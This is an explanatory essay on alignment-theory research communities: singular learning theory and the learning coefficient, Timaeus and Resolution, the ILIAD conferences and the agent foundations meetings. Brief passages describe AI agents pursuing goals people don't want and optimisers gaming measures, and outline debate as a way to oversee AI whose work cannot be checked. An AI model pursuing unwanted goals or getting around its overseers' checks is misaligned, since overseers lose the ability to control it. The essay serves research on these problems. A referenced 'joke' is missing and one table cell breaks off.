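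The organisers later reported roughly 140 online participants and 40 in person in a funding bid on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to support. If all 40 stayed for the whole second week, they contributed at most 360 person-days, a little over half the low estimate for the first ILIAD. The organisers also recorded more than 30 hours of lectures. Filan, who took a week off to listen, said viewers can hear him asking "kind of basic questions" on the recordings.

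The Developmental Interpretability Conference followed in November at Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that provided free food and lodging. The conference filled up in advance. According to Timaeus, academics came from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. Its subject was narrower than the summit's. Developmental interpretability is the attempt to understand a network by studying how its internal structure forms during training, as a biologist might study an embryo to understand an animal.

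### What the learning coefficient measures

Let w stand for all of a model's parameters, and let K(w) be how much worse the model predicts with those parameters than with the best ones. K is zero at the best settings and positive everywhere else. With the logarithmic factor written out, the volume of settings with K(w) below a small ε is roughly

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears.

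Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, each between −1 and 1. Each adds its square to the error, so K = x² + y². The settings with K below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. This area is proportional to the first power of ε, so λ = 1.

A tiny two-layer network might multiply its input by x and then the result by y. If the correct output is always zero, only the product xy matters, and K = x²y² for inputs of typical size 1. K is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross.

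To find the area where x²y² < ε, write δ for √ε, so that the condition becomes |xy| < δ. The four quarters of the square are alike, so it is enough to measure the quarter where x and y are positive:

1. For x below δ, every y from 0 to 1 qualifies. This strip has area δ.
2. For x above δ, y has to be below δ/x. Adding up these thin strips from x = δ to x = 1 gives δ · log(1/δ).
3. The four quarters together have area 4δ(1 + log(1/δ)), which equals 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

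The power of ε is now 1/2, so λ = 1/2, and the logarithm gives m = 2. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003 and the region around the cross about 0.22, roughly 700 times as much.

The centre of the cross, where two lines of perfect settings meet, is a singularity. Classical statistics assumes a single best setting with the error rising around it like a bowl, in which case λ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. In many of them, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out doesn't change what the network does. Murfet finds that kind of symmetry fairly boring because it is present everywhere. He is more interested in the fact that different solutions to the same task can have different amounts of freedom, and so different values of λ.

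For a realistic network, nobody can work out the volume by adding up strips. Watanabe instead used a theorem from algebraic geometry called resolution of singularities. It guarantees a change of coordinates that makes K look like a product of powers near any point, as x²y² already does. One can then calculate λ from the exponents and from how much the new coordinates stretch or shrink volume.

### Why the lower coefficient wins

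A Bayesian learner starts with its belief spread over all parameter settings and shifts it towards those that predict the data well. After n examples, its belief in a setting with excess error K has typically been multiplied by about e^(−nK), relative to a setting with no excess error. This factor is close to 1 when K is far below 1/n and close to 0 when K is far above it, so the belief left around a solution is roughly the volume of nearby settings with K below 1/n. By the volume formula, that is about n^(−λ), ignoring the logarithm.

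The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of the belief left there. If L is the average loss per example at the region's best setting, then

F ≈ nL + λ log n

plus smaller terms. Most of the belief ends up in the region with the lowest F. When two solutions have the same loss, λ decides between them. With 10,000 examples, a solution with λ = 1/2 beats one with λ = 1 by a factor of about √10,000, or 100, and the logarithm in the cross example would increase its lead.

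The formula also implies that a learner can switch abruptly from one solution to another as the number of examples grows, which singular learning theorists call a phase transition. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, but its λ is higher by 2. B overtakes A once 0.01n exceeds 2 log n, at about 1,460 examples. At 500 examples the odds favour A by about 1,700 to 1, and at 3,000 they favour B by more than a million to 1. This example leaves out the smaller terms, and Murfet said that one of them was large enough to matter in his group's experiments.

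### Measuring it in a real network

Applying this to a large network required a way to measure λ. Murfet was "extremely pessimistic" about finding one, because working out the coefficient for a single type of model could occupy a PhD student and take serious algebraic geometry. Wei and Edmund Lau, a PhD student at Melbourne, tried an approximate method that needed little computation anyway. With Murfet and George Wang, they developed it into an estimator of the *local* learning coefficient, the value of λ around one trained network.

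The estimator starts from the trained parameters w* and takes many small steps that reduce the loss, with random noise added to each step and a pull that keeps the parameters near w*. It records how far the average loss rises above the loss at w*. Where many nearby settings work equally well, the noise does little damage, and the estimate is low. In symbols, the estimate is

nβ × (average loss − loss at w*)

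where β sets how strongly the process prefers low loss. One can check the formula on the one-parameter models with errors w² and w⁴, whose coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. For w², the noise spreads w out in a bell curve on which w² averages 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

The estimates are harder to check for large networks, because the true value is rarely known. Miki Aoyagi had derived it for deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices. Zach Furman and Lau found the estimates accurate for such networks with up to 100 million parameters. Murfet warned that these networks are simpler than real ones in ways that matter, and that the figures for language models are probably wrong in absolute terms. He trusted changes in the estimate more, since a sudden rise or fall during training seems to reflect a real change inside the network.

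Researchers have mostly used the estimator to look for such changes. Hoogland and colleagues found that a language model with 3 million parameters went through four or five stages of learning, most of them hard to see in its loss curve. Later, Wang and colleagues measured the coefficient for one part of a network at a time while holding the other weights fixed. This "refined" version helped them find a previously unknown circuit in a language model. Hoogland discussed this finding with Filan (2024) in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*. By February 2025, Timaeus could run the estimator on models with billions of parameters, and often needed only a few hundred samples for a consistent result. That removed the most obvious practical objection to the theory, although consistent results can still be inaccurate.

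### What was already under way

The paper on the estimator appeared in August 2023, two months after the summit, but it probably wasn't a result of it, since Murfet recalled in May 2024 that his group had written the paper "a couple of years ago". A second paper, by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues, showed that both Bayesian learning and ordinary training of a toy model of superposition move from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. According to the funding bid on Manifund, a lecture at the summit had already included preliminary results from this work. Four of the paper's five authors were at Melbourne. It's unclear whether the fifth, Jake Mendel, then an independent researcher, joined because of the summit.

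The summit doesn't seem to have produced the central idea of developmental interpretability, though it may have helped turn an existing plan into a published research agenda. The organisers told donors that the summit "culminated in" developmental interpretability, but in the same bid they credited Murfet with proposing it first, in a plan that grew out of online seminars he ran. Hoogland had also been writing about singular learning theory for alignment researchers since January 2023.

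The summit's clearest products were teaching materials, namely the lectures and Liam Carroll's five-part introduction to the theory. The introduction came out between 15 and 24 June 2023, according to Timaeus' *Latest News*, and the timing suggests that the summit was his deadline. The Oxford organisers recommended this introduction to applicants.

The summit also helped to raise money. When Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden asked donors to fund six months of research, they listed it first among their achievements. They had not yet founded an organisation and had no other funding, so without the summit they would have had much less to show. They received $142,000 and in October 2023 announced Timaeus, with Hoogland as executive director.

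The best evidence that the meetings led to new mathematics comes from one at Wytham, organised by Timaeus's founders. Murfet said that he and his student Will Troiani had an idea about error correction there while he was talking with specialists in linear logic, which he had studied earlier. Some alignment researchers had reasoned that training might favour the solution with the shortest description, and worried about what such a solution would do. Murfet and Troiani noticed that training can instead favour a longer program that tolerates mistakes over a short one that fails at the slightest disturbance, because more of the settings around the longer program still work. The longer program can have the lower learning coefficient, λ.

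Murfet published the idea in March 2024, and he and Troiani followed it with a paper, "Programs as Singularities", in April 2025. The two already worked together and might have had the idea in Melbourne. But the linear logicians were at Wytham by invitation, and the organizers of a conference on alignment or deep learning would have had little reason to invite them.

### Objections to the theory's relevance

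Timaeus's founders said they thought the strongest criticism of their agenda was that phase transitions, though they do happen in neural networks, might be rare or have little to do with the structures that matter for safety. In a comment on the announcement by van Wingerden and colleagues, a reader asked whether anyone had shown that phase transitions occur in networks larger than toy models. The reader pointed out that sudden drops in the loss are common but don't by themselves amount to phase transitions in the physicist's sense. One of the researchers agreed that nobody had shown that phase transitions occur in realistic networks, but was reasonably confident that they would turn out to.

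Evidence from the next four months supported the agenda more than its terminology. The 3-million-parameter model did learn in stages, but the changes were not always fast, so Timaeus began to call them "developmental stages". Murfet suspected that large models rarely show a clear jump because they learn so many things at once. A model may make no progress on one skill while it steadily memorises the names of US presidents, so its overall loss keeps falling.

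A deeper problem is that companies train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent, not Bayesian learning. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the loss on small batches of data. The free energy formula describes where a Bayesian learner's belief would settle, and nobody has proved that gradient descent ends up in the same place. Murfet accepted this, but answered that the two agree in the toy model of superposition, and that the local learning coefficient is meaningful even without the Bayesian interpretation, because it measures how the loss responds when the weights are disturbed. This is a good defence of using the coefficient as a measurement, but a weaker one of using the theory to predict what training will produce.

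Filan raised another objection, inspired by a critical post by Joar Skalse. Neural networks are simpler than they look because so many of their parameter settings are equivalent, but that alone doesn't explain why they generalise well, though people sometimes say it does. How well a network does on new data depends on *which* behaviour those settings share, and a wrong answer can have many equivalent settings too. Murfet called the question subtle. In the Bayesian theory, the expected excess error on new data is about λ/n, so halving λ halves the error, but he couldn't say exactly how this carries over to a network trained in the usual way. For now, he thought, researchers could use the theory to predict which of two similar solutions training was more likely to produce, then test the prediction. This seems right, but it leaves Skalse's question mostly open, because researchers still have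 to find out which behaviours have a low λ.

Even a correct theory of deep learning might not help with alignment. Murfet hopes it would, because companies align their models largely by changing the training data. Some patterns in data, such as arithmetic, explain a great deal of the world and may become deeply embedded in a model. The patterns that developers add to make it behave well may be shallower, and may be the first to break in unfamiliar conditions. Murfet would like to measure how deeply each pattern is embedded and how easily it breaks. He admitted in 2024 that this was a motivating story without much support yet.

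A better theory might also help companies build more powerful AI before anyone can make it safe. Murfet thought singular learning theory could do harm if AI progress was about to stall for lack of theory, because it could get progress moving again. Otherwise, powerful systems would arrive anyway and the theory would add little to the danger. He leaned towards the second view because deep learning had come so far with almost no theory, but said he would reconsider if progress stalled. Nothing since 2024 suggests such a stall. Timaeus decides case by case whether to publish.

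### One attendee's account

Most of what is known about the summit comes from people who organised it or spoke at it. An exception is *My hopes for alignment* (October 2023), a post by someone who attended in Berkeley and later got poor results with the methods, apparently because the quantity being estimated was too noisy. The writer concluded that singular learning theory was a lot of mathematics with little connection to real systems, and stopped following it for a few months.

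A weekend hackathon project by Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob changed the attendee's mind. It tested the theory on a small network learning modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock). As predicted, the learning coefficient rose when the loss fell. The attendee called this "the most beautiful verification of a theoretical prediction in my lifetime" and began to hope for a theorem that would treat AIs and human brains as learning systems and bound how far an AI's values could drift from those of a human brain.

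So two weeks of lectures interested this person enough to try the theory, but only a successful experiment persuaded them. They also worried that Timaeus might spend too much time on academics who would never contribute to the theory, and that it was neglecting reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Timaeus did eventually work on reinforcement learning, and its news page for January 2026 lists a paper on how such learning happens in stages.

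### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus grew from four people in October 2023 to eight in February 2025, when it had about $2.5 million for the year. It was also working with the UK government's AI Security Institute on whether singular learning theory can be used to distinguish a model that has memorised the answers to a test from one that has learned the skill. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that 10 to 50 people work full-time in the wider field, including some who study how networks learn without using the theory.

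In June 2026 *Sequent*, by Geoffrey Irving, Alex HT and colleagues, announced a new nonprofit of the same name for alignment research that combines theory, experiments and automation. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Four of the seven founders came from Timaeus: Hoogland, van Wingerden, Marco Cozzi and Murfet, who had given up a tenured post to work on alignment. Gietelink Oldenziel, who was not a founder, had gone on to run ILIAD, where singular learning theory has had its own track.

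After two weeks, the founders changed their startup's name from Sequent to Resolution because another startup was already called Sequent. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the new name refers partly to the resolution of singularities. That summer, Resolution received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is initial funding, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing it needs.

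The founders thought singular learning theory might show developers when to step in during training, but not what behaviour to aim for. They therefore did not claim it could solve alignment by itself, and wanted to combine it with research on how people can supervise very capable AI. Resolution also conceded that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works at the largest scale. That must include Timaeus, which had been working for more than two and a half years.

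It's unclear whether Timaeus will continue as a separate organisation. New models were still appearing in July 2026 on its account at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but three of its four founders and other Timaeus researchers now work at Resolution.

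## Meetings for several schools of theory: ILIAD and the Carnegie Mellon conferences

In August 2024, the organisers of ILIAD gathered proponents of at least five approaches to alignment in Berkeley. They believed that nobody yet knows which theory will matter and that the schools should test each other's ideas in the meantime. The singular learning theorists, by contrast, had picked one branch of mathematics and then looked for people who could apply it to alignment. The Agent Foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon also brings together people working on different theories, but only theories of agency, and it has less than a third as many participants as ILIAD.

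### The case for a common forum

Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had made much of this case before they founded ILIAD. In the dialogue *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, they and Matt MacDermott assumed that agent foundations is worth doing and asked how to strengthen it. They viewed the field broadly, with MIRI's work on logic and decision theory as one part, and wanted it to include more approaches.

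MacDermott wanted to recruit widely because most accounts of how AI could go wrong, he argued, involve agents pursuing goals that people don't want them to pursue, and existing mathematical theories of agency are little help in understanding or preventing this. He thought better theories might be within reach because so few people had looked for them. If many people with different expertise tried, a small fraction might discover something fundamental. He expected the claim that better theories might be within reach to be the controversial one, and his argument depends mostly on it. A neglected problem may still be very hard, and his only other support for the claim was that nobody had collected much evidence that this one can't be solved.

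Ammann argued that researchers with different approaches can correct each other only where they meet. She wanted the field to use a broad range of methods and assumptions to answer a narrow set of questions.

Gietelink Oldenziel compared the task to a venture capitalist's. He thought much scientific progress comes from small groups that build up specific knowledge over many years. Outsiders find such groups hard to judge, because a group may have solved three parts of a problem and still have no results on the fourth. Some groups are wrong, and a few are frauds. Since nobody can reliably tell in advance which groups will succeed, he wanted to bet on many of them.

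This is a good argument for funding several schools, but it doesn't follow that they should meet. Suppose each of five schools independently has a one in ten chance of having found the right concepts. The chance that at least one is right is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the schools meet every summer until they all share one set of concepts, the field gains only if that set has a better than 41% chance of being right. The commenter who objected to too much guidance had a related worry, and cited Shannon, Darwin and Faraday as scientists whose open-ended curiosity came before their theories.

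A better reason to meet is that each school assumes something that another school studies. The table shows this for four of the five tracks at the first ILIAD and lists their leaders as given in *Announcing ILIAD*.

| Track | Leader | What it tries to explain | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational mechanics | Paul Riechers | What an ideal predictor has to keep track of | That training produces something close to an ideal predictor |
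| Singular learning theory | Jesse Hoogland | Which of several equally accurate solutions a learner will favour | That somebody can tell which of the solutions are safe |
| Agent foundations | Daniel Hermann | How an agent should reason, decide and cooperate | That the AI system is an agent with beliefs and goals |
| Causal incentives | Tom Everitt | What an agent would gain by influencing | That somebody has chosen the right variables for the diagram |

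For example, a researcher who draws causal diagrams has to start with a list of variables, and John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions is about where such a list might come from. A researcher who uses computational mechanics can calculate what a perfect predictor would represent, but needs a theory of learning to know whether a real network will learn that representation. These researchers can benefit from one another's work without giving up their own approaches, so the meetings need not reduce the number of approaches being tried.

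### Whether to become an ordinary academic field

MacDermott's main question in the dialogue was whether agent foundations should keep its idiosyncratic form or start to look like a normal academic subject. The three ran out of time before settling it, but they discussed how to get academics involved.

Gietelink Oldenziel was more interested in academia's people than in its institutions. He thought the alignment field was using a tiny fraction of the world's scientific talent, while many of the promising young people it attracted were redoing work that already existed. But he guessed that 90–95% of academic work in science and mathematics was irrelevant or bad, which he called a conservative estimate.

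MacDermott proposed a "reverse MATS". MATS is a training programme in which experienced alignment researchers mentor newcomers. In the reverse version, a junior person who had read a lot about alignment would become a research assistant to an established scientist in, say, complexity science or information theory, and the two would look for a connection between their subjects. The scientist would mentor the junior person, who could spot mistakes that alignment researchers already know about.

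Ammann liked the idea but didn't think it should centre on junior researchers. She wanted to know how the right scientists would hear of the programme, why they would join, and what they would need once they had. MacDermott expected organisers would have to approach people one at a time. This would be easiest with scientists who worked on something closely related or already had some interest in alignment. Anyone else would need a cold pitch, and he knew of no introduction that made a common-sense case for basic research on agency and also looked respectable enough for an academic to cite in support of a project.

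Gietelink Oldenziel wanted to approach scientists who cared about alignment itself, because some people simply apply the word to their existing work. They also had to believe that the problem needs new theory and accept that large language models are here to stay. He found that acceptance surprisingly rare in AI departments. A reader suggested this was because large models had made whole careers of clever work on language processing irrelevant, and researchers who enjoy having ideas may resent a field where progress also takes $100 million of computing.

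He also argued that ideas, rather than money, win academics over. In his view, a scientist has to see that a problem is interesting and solvable, and that the methods they have spent years learning might work on it. If he is right, a conference is a sensible way to recruit, because a specialist in information theory can hear about several schools' problems in a week and see whether any look familiar. Reverse MATS is more efficient for recruiting someone organisers have already identified, but a conference doesn't require organisers to guess beforehand which problems suit a researcher's expertise.

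### The first ILIAD

Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel announced the conference on 5 June 2024, about six months after the dialogue. Applications closed on 30 June, and the conference opened on 28 August at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. The organisers called its theme "ecumenical" and said the goal was to find the "True Names" of AI alignment. Wentworth uses that phrase for a mathematical definition of a concept that still works when a powerful optimiser searches for ways around it. Ordinary measures tend to fail that test because of Goodhart's law.

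The eleven confirmed speakers included the people who started several of the approaches, among them James Crutchfield (computational mechanics), Vanessa Kosoy (infra-Bayesianism) and Wentworth (natural abstractions). They also included Scott Garrabrant, who had left MIRI with its agent foundations team that June, and Daniel Murfet and Hoogland from singular learning theory.

Wentworth also led the fifth track, "How It All Fits Together", about the field's history and direction. It was the only track whose subject did not belong to a single school. Wentworth later praised the conference, though as a speaker and track leader he was not a neutral judge.

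Participants could follow all, some or none of the tracks, and could propose and lead their own sessions. In the comments on *Announcing ILIAD*, one applicant promised to make citrus sodas at the conference and perhaps run two panels on them, but had left this out of the application because it seemed far out of scope. The applicant wasn't accepted, and an organiser replied that there had been some tough choices because there were many more applications than places.

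So the freedom began only after a selective admissions process. The organisers wanted a common forum and had avoided committing to one theory, but they still had to judge which people, and in effect which approaches, were worth a place.

Participants could ask for help with travel or accommodation. Lighthaven had beds for 60% of them, in shared rooms. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel reported an attendance of about 120 when they released nine papers from the conference the following spring, so roughly 50 people had to stay elsewhere. According to a grant report on Manifund, Manuel Baltieri, a researcher based in Japan, received $3,000 left over from another workshop so that he could attend.

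### ODYSSEY and AENEID

The second ILIAD, ODYSSEY, took place in August 2025, with the same venue and unconference format. Its organisers added two topics, debate and scalable oversight, to the previous year's four. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as one solution in 2018.

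Debate can be surprisingly powerful in simple cases. Suppose an AI system presents a calculation with a million steps, and a human judge has time to check only one of them:

1. The system states the result it had reached halfway through.
2. A second system, which thinks the answer is wrong, has to say whether the mistake is in the first half or the second.
3. They repeat this with the disputed half, and then with half of that.
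4. After 20 rounds one step remains, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The judge checks it.

A competent and honest second system can always show the judge a wrong step if there is a mistake, but not if there is none. Theorists want to know how far this holds for questions of judgement, such as whether a plan is safe, that don't break down into steps anyone can check.

The new topics changed the mix of research at ILIAD. Debate theorists can do useful work without a view on what an agent is. Their results are instructions for supervising a system, whereas agent foundations researchers mostly want to understand one. The wider range gives more people a reason to come, but it also makes two randomly chosen participants less likely to be able to follow each other's work.

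The organisers' website, as Longterm Wiki preserved it after the event, names fourteen confirmed attendees of ODYSSEY. Six of them had been confirmed speakers in 2024: Riechers, Hoogland, Murfet, Wentworth, Adam Shai and Lucius Bushnaq. The others included Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work; Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon and the Santa Fe Institute; Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for a few days in November 2023; and Andrew Critch, a veteran of MIRI's workshops. *Announcing ILIAD2* had also listed Garrabrant and Crutchfield as attendees. They are missing from the later list, so either they dropped out or the list is incomplete.

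These names suggest a stable core of participants and a fair number of newcomers. But the organisers chose which names to advertise, and the other 85 or more participants may have been quite different.

Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people at its third conference, AENEID, in August 2026, which is 25–67% more than came in 2024. It kept the topics of ODYSSEY and referred applicants to the schedule of the first ILIAD as a guide, so it probably did not intend to change the format much. If everyone stayed for all five days, AENEID would total 750 to 1,000 person-days, compared with about 570 for MIRI's seven long workshops over a year and a half.

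### Organisers and money

Open Philanthropy paid for much, and possibly all, of ODYSSEY. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists two grants for the conference, totaling $326,630, to Epistea, a Czech nonprofit. Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference* dates them to March 2025 and records a change in the amount in September, the month after the conference.

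That comes to about $3,300 for each of the 100 participants, or $650 a day each over five days. In the 2023 dialogue, Ammann had asked the other two what they would do for the field with $500,000 and two full-time staff. The conference cost nearly two-thirds of that amount.

Open Philanthropy classed the grants as capacity building, meaning that it was paying to develop the field, so it did not need to think that any particular theorem presented at ODYSSEY was important. In 2016, by contrast, its advisers examined MIRI's papers and found them unimpressive. The newer kind of judgement is harder to prove wrong, since a field can grow for years before anyone knows whether its results are useful.

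The theorists depend heavily on one funder, Open Philanthropy. It had also given $7.5 million in general support in 2022 and 2023 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs Lighthaven. If Open Philanthropy lost interest in theory, all five schools would lose their shared meeting.

Some of the money came from individuals. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, donated to Gietelink Oldenziel and wrote in *My 2025 donations so far* that he was still excited about the donation. But he had become more sceptical of conferences and workshops. There were so many that he wondered whether people got value from them or were "mainly using them as a way to feel high-status". He worried less about this for agent foundations conferences. Ngo was among the advertised attendees of ODYSSEY, so he knew something about what he was funding but also had some reason to view it favourably.

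The conference series has since become an organisation, The Iliad Project, which describes itself on a draft website as a scientific nonprofit for foundational research in alignment theory. Its first training programme was a research residency piloted with PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment. The pilot developed into the four-week Iliad Intensive and a three-month fellowship with mentors.

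One 2026 Intensive was due to start at Lighthaven on the Monday after AENEID. Iliad selects applicants by its estimate of their mathematical strength and offers each Intensive participant $5,000 for travel and housing. In a post advertising jobs at Iliad, it reported that the number of applicants had grown tenfold with each round since April.

The Intensive resembles a course on agent foundations that MacDermott suggested in the 2023 dialogue. Gietelink Oldenziel thought the course should aim to convince academics that the subject has substance. He compared it to Euclid's geometry, which he thought had few direct applications but had shown Descartes, Newton and many others what a successful theory looks like. Few professors can leave their jobs for four weeks to take a course, so the Intensive is better suited to students and people between posts. The problem that reverse MATS was meant to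 solve therefore remains.

### The conferences at Carnegie Mellon

The organisers of the March 2025 conference in Pittsburgh offered 30 to 40 places. Their *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* lists seventeen possible topics, mostly in decision theory, logic and the theory of abstraction.

The joke refers to a real problem. Suppose a blackmailer can predict how people respond to threats and threatens only those it expects to pay. The victim can pay $100 or suffer $1,000 of damage. Once the threat has arrived, paying is cheaper, so an agent that decides by the consequences of each act will pay. But an agent that always refuses will never receive a threat from a perfect predictor, so it loses nothing.

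If the predictor is wrong with probability e, the agent that refuses loses 1,000e on average, because it receives a threat only by mistake. The agent that pays loses 100(1 − e) on average. Refusing is better when e is below 1/11, or about 9%. Supporters of updateless decision theory, one of the topics, think an agent should choose its whole policy this way and then stick to it, even after learning that it was unlucky and the threat is real. In the acausal version, the two agents never communicate, and each works out what the other would do.

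Another topic was ontological crises, in which an agent has a goal defined in terms of one picture of the world and then learns that the picture is wrong. For example, a system whose goal is to protect people's souls has to decide what to do if it comes to believe that souls don't exist. The theoretical problem is defining how a goal should carry over from the old picture to the new one.

All of this is narrower than ILIAD's programme, and most of it would have been familiar at MIRI's workshops. The conference still covered several schools of theory, because its topics included infra-Bayesianism and the natural abstraction hypothesis, whose proponents work outside MIRI's logic tradition to different degrees. Participants paid for their own travel and lodging. Papers were due on 17 February, three weeks after applications, and the organisers did not ask for exclusive rights to them. Participants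 could also submit talks. The commenter who remembered the 2023 conference called it "great".

Iliad planned for about 35 people in March 2026 and described the topics more briefly, as decision theory, learning theory, abstractions and world models, causality, logical induction, and bounded optimality (the study of the best an agent can do with limited computing power). When a local student asked whether to apply without anything to contribute, Iliad said to go ahead, though space was limited. Neither announcement names any speakers, which is reasonable for a meeting of this size, where anyone who attends might give a talk.

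### The workshops on boundaries

Two workshops in 2024, smaller still, were about boundaries, the idea that one can describe an agent by what separates it from its surroundings, as a membrane separates a cell from the fluid around it. Mathematically, the inside and the outside affect each other only through the boundary, so someone who knew the state of the boundary would learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Some researchers hope to define safe behaviour for an AI system as leaving the boundaries of people and institutions intact, without having to write down everything that people value.

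Thirteen people, including Critch, Garrabrant, Baltieri and Abram Demski, met for three days in February 2024 to discuss the concept. The organisers then invited more people with strong mathematical backgrounds to a five-day workshop to turn the idea into models. This was close to MIRI's approach of inviting selected guests and asking them to produce mathematics on a single topic.

These events share some participants. Of the thirteen people at the February workshop, Garrabrant was a confirmed speaker at the first ILIAD, and Critch and Adam Goldstein were among the advertised attendees of ODYSSEY. Demski took part in the 2025 conference at Carnegie Mellon and wrote papers for both of the first two ILIADs. A small workshop can also lead into a large conference, as it did for Baltieri, another of the thirteen, who had funding for a flight to the first ILIAD.

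### What different sizes allow

These meetings differ partly in what share of the other participants each person can talk to. Suppose each participant can have six serious conversations a day, each with a different person. Three days allow 18 conversations, more than enough for everyone at the February workshop on boundaries. Five days allow 30, which would cover nearly all of the other 34 people at a Carnegie Mellon conference, a quarter of the other participants at the first ILIAD, and 15% at an ILIAD with 200 people.

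Large meetings are better for finding someone with a rare skill. If one theorist in fifty knows some piece of mathematics, the chance that at least one of them is at a meeting of 35 is about 51%. At a meeting of 120 it is 91%. An attendee who needs that theorist must still find them, and tracks help only if both choose the same one. People tend to choose the track about their own subject, so a conference with tracks can turn into four small meetings at the same venue. The unconference sessions and Wentworth's track were ILIAD's main protection against that.

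Demski, who has attended several of these meetings, wrote in *Research Reflections* in late 2025 that he and his research partners had slowly drifted apart over the course of a decade. He thought this was because nobody agrees on the basic concepts of AI safety, so researchers have to follow their own taste, and two people's tastes eventually differ about something important.

At Carnegie Mellon in March 2025, Demski gave roughly the talk he had been giving for a year, and afterwards had an excited conversation about it with Garrabrant. It was much like their earlier conversations, but this one affected Demski's research. He spent part of the summer writing a paper for ODYSSEY about the ideas it gave him. He also had several discussions with Cole Wyeth at Carnegie Mellon that brought their views closer together, and they stayed in touch.

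Demski and Garrabrant's team had left MIRI eight months before the conference, and a week in the same building may have given them the chance to talk in person that they used to have at the office. If so, small conferences became more valuable to the field when MIRI stopped employing agent foundations researchers. Demski and Garrabrant had already been colleagues for years, so the discussions with Wyeth are better evidence that a small meeting can build new working relationships.

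The benefit at ODYSSEY was that Demski came to see Wentworth's work as urgent, after finding it interesting for years without using it. This was because of "Condensation," a paper by Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher. The paper extends Wentworth's mathematics, though Eisenstat disagrees with some of Wentworth's philosophy.

The mathematics shows why someone might build on Wentworth's work without sharing his outlook. Wentworth calls a summary of two sets of data a natural latent if you can work it out from either set alone and if, once you know it, neither set helps you predict the other. Suppose somebody flips a bent coin 2,000 times and gives the first thousand results to Alice and the rest to Bob. The coin's bias very nearly meets both conditions. Alice and Bob can each estimate it closely from their own results, and if Alice already knows it, her results don't help her predict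 Bob's.

Now suppose two learners use different summaries, S and T, of the same two sets of data, and that both summaries meet the conditions exactly:

1. You can work out T from the first set alone, and also from the second set alone.
2. Once you know S, the two sets are independent. So T worked out from the first set is independent of T worked out from the second.
3. But these are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. So once you know S, you know T.
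4. The same argument with S and T exchanged shows that T determines S.

The two learners therefore have the same information in different forms, and translating between them is possible in principle. Wentworth hopes the same will be true of people and AI systems. Real data meet the theorem's conditions only approximately, so useful versions of it have to limit the error. The theorem also doesn't establish that any given learner will use natural latents. But it is neutral enough that researchers who disagree about what concepts are can all use it.

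Garrabrant's finite factored sets also start from independence, but he uses them to learn something about order in time from probabilities alone. Take two switches, A and B, and let C record whether their positions differ. One can specify each of the four possible outcomes by giving the positions of A and B, in which case C depends on both and comes after them. One can equally well give A and C, in which case B depends on both and comes last. If A and B are independent of each other in the data, but neither is independent of C, only the first description fits.

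In his paper for ODYSSEY, Demski followed Garrabrant and treated each variable as a way of dividing up the possible outcomes. Eisenstat used the standard definition of a random variable and studied how one variable can map to another. After comparing the two papers, Demski decided Eisenstat's definition was better and wanted to rewrite his own work using it. He hoped this would lead to a single theory of when it makes sense to describe something as an agent. The philosopher Steve Petersen similarly wanted to combine Eisenstat's, Wentworth's, and his own theories of abstraction with Daniel Dennett's account of "real patterns".

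An ILIAD organiser replied to Demski that they had started the conference because they felt that research directions had much more in common than people assumed. In the 2023 dialogue, the reason for having many schools was that they would see different things, whereas the organiser's reply suggests that they may all be seeing the same thing. Both can be true, but they lead to different expectations. Agreement among the schools is encouraging if they are converging because each has found part of the truth, but much less so if the same few dozen people simply keep meeting.

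Demski's account is not enough to decide between these. He felt the convergence with Garrabrant, Eisenstat and one other researcher, all from his usual circle. He warned that they might not share the feeling, and he could describe the point of convergence only as something he had glimpsed. Another reader had noticed the same ingredients, including category theory and imprecise probability, in many people's work, but could not say what they added up to.

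Demski's paper started from a conversation with Garrabrant, who later explained that he had meant something significantly different by the ideas Demski took from the conversation. Demski remained interested in both versions.

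## Whether theorists should meet apart from mainstream AI safety research

In December 2024, less than four months after the first ILIAD conference, John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that theorists needed more venues like it and a community mostly separate from the rest of AI safety. Some of the most pointed replies came from other theorists, including an organiser of ILIAD, which he had praised.

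### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth begins with a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is. He thinks most alignment researchers similarly work on problems where they can make progress, rather than on those that might decide whether humanity survives. He assumes this rather than arguing for it, and refers readers who disagree to earlier posts. He then discusses how the field got there and what to do about it, so readers who reject his premise have little reason to accept his remedy.

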